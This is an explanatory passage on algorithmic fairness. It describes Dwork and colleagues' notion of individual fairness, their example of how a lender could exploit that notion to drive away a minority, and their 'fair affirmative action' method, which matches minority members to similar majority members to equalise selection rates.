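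Dwork and colleagues preferred individual fairness, which requires similar chances of each outcome for people who are similar for the task. This rule keeps the parity gap small when the groups are similar. When the groups differ, the rule can leave a large gap, and a hostile company can exploit the rule. In their example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and nine tenths of its members have low credit scores, compared with one tenth of everyone else. A lender could show people with low scores an offensive advertisement, which would drive away most of the minority but only a small share of other customers, while still treating similar people alike.

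They therefore still required parity in such cases but combined it with individual fairness inside each group. Their method, "fair affirmative action", first matches each minority member to similar people in the majority, spreading the matches evenly across the whole majority. It then chooses the majority's chances of each outcome, considering the lender's preferences for both groups, and gives each minority member the average chances of their matches. Selection rates are equal, and similar people within each group still get similar treatment, so a lender cannot meet the target by picking minority members arbitrarily. Similar people in different groups may get different treatment, but the matching keeps those differences small where it can.
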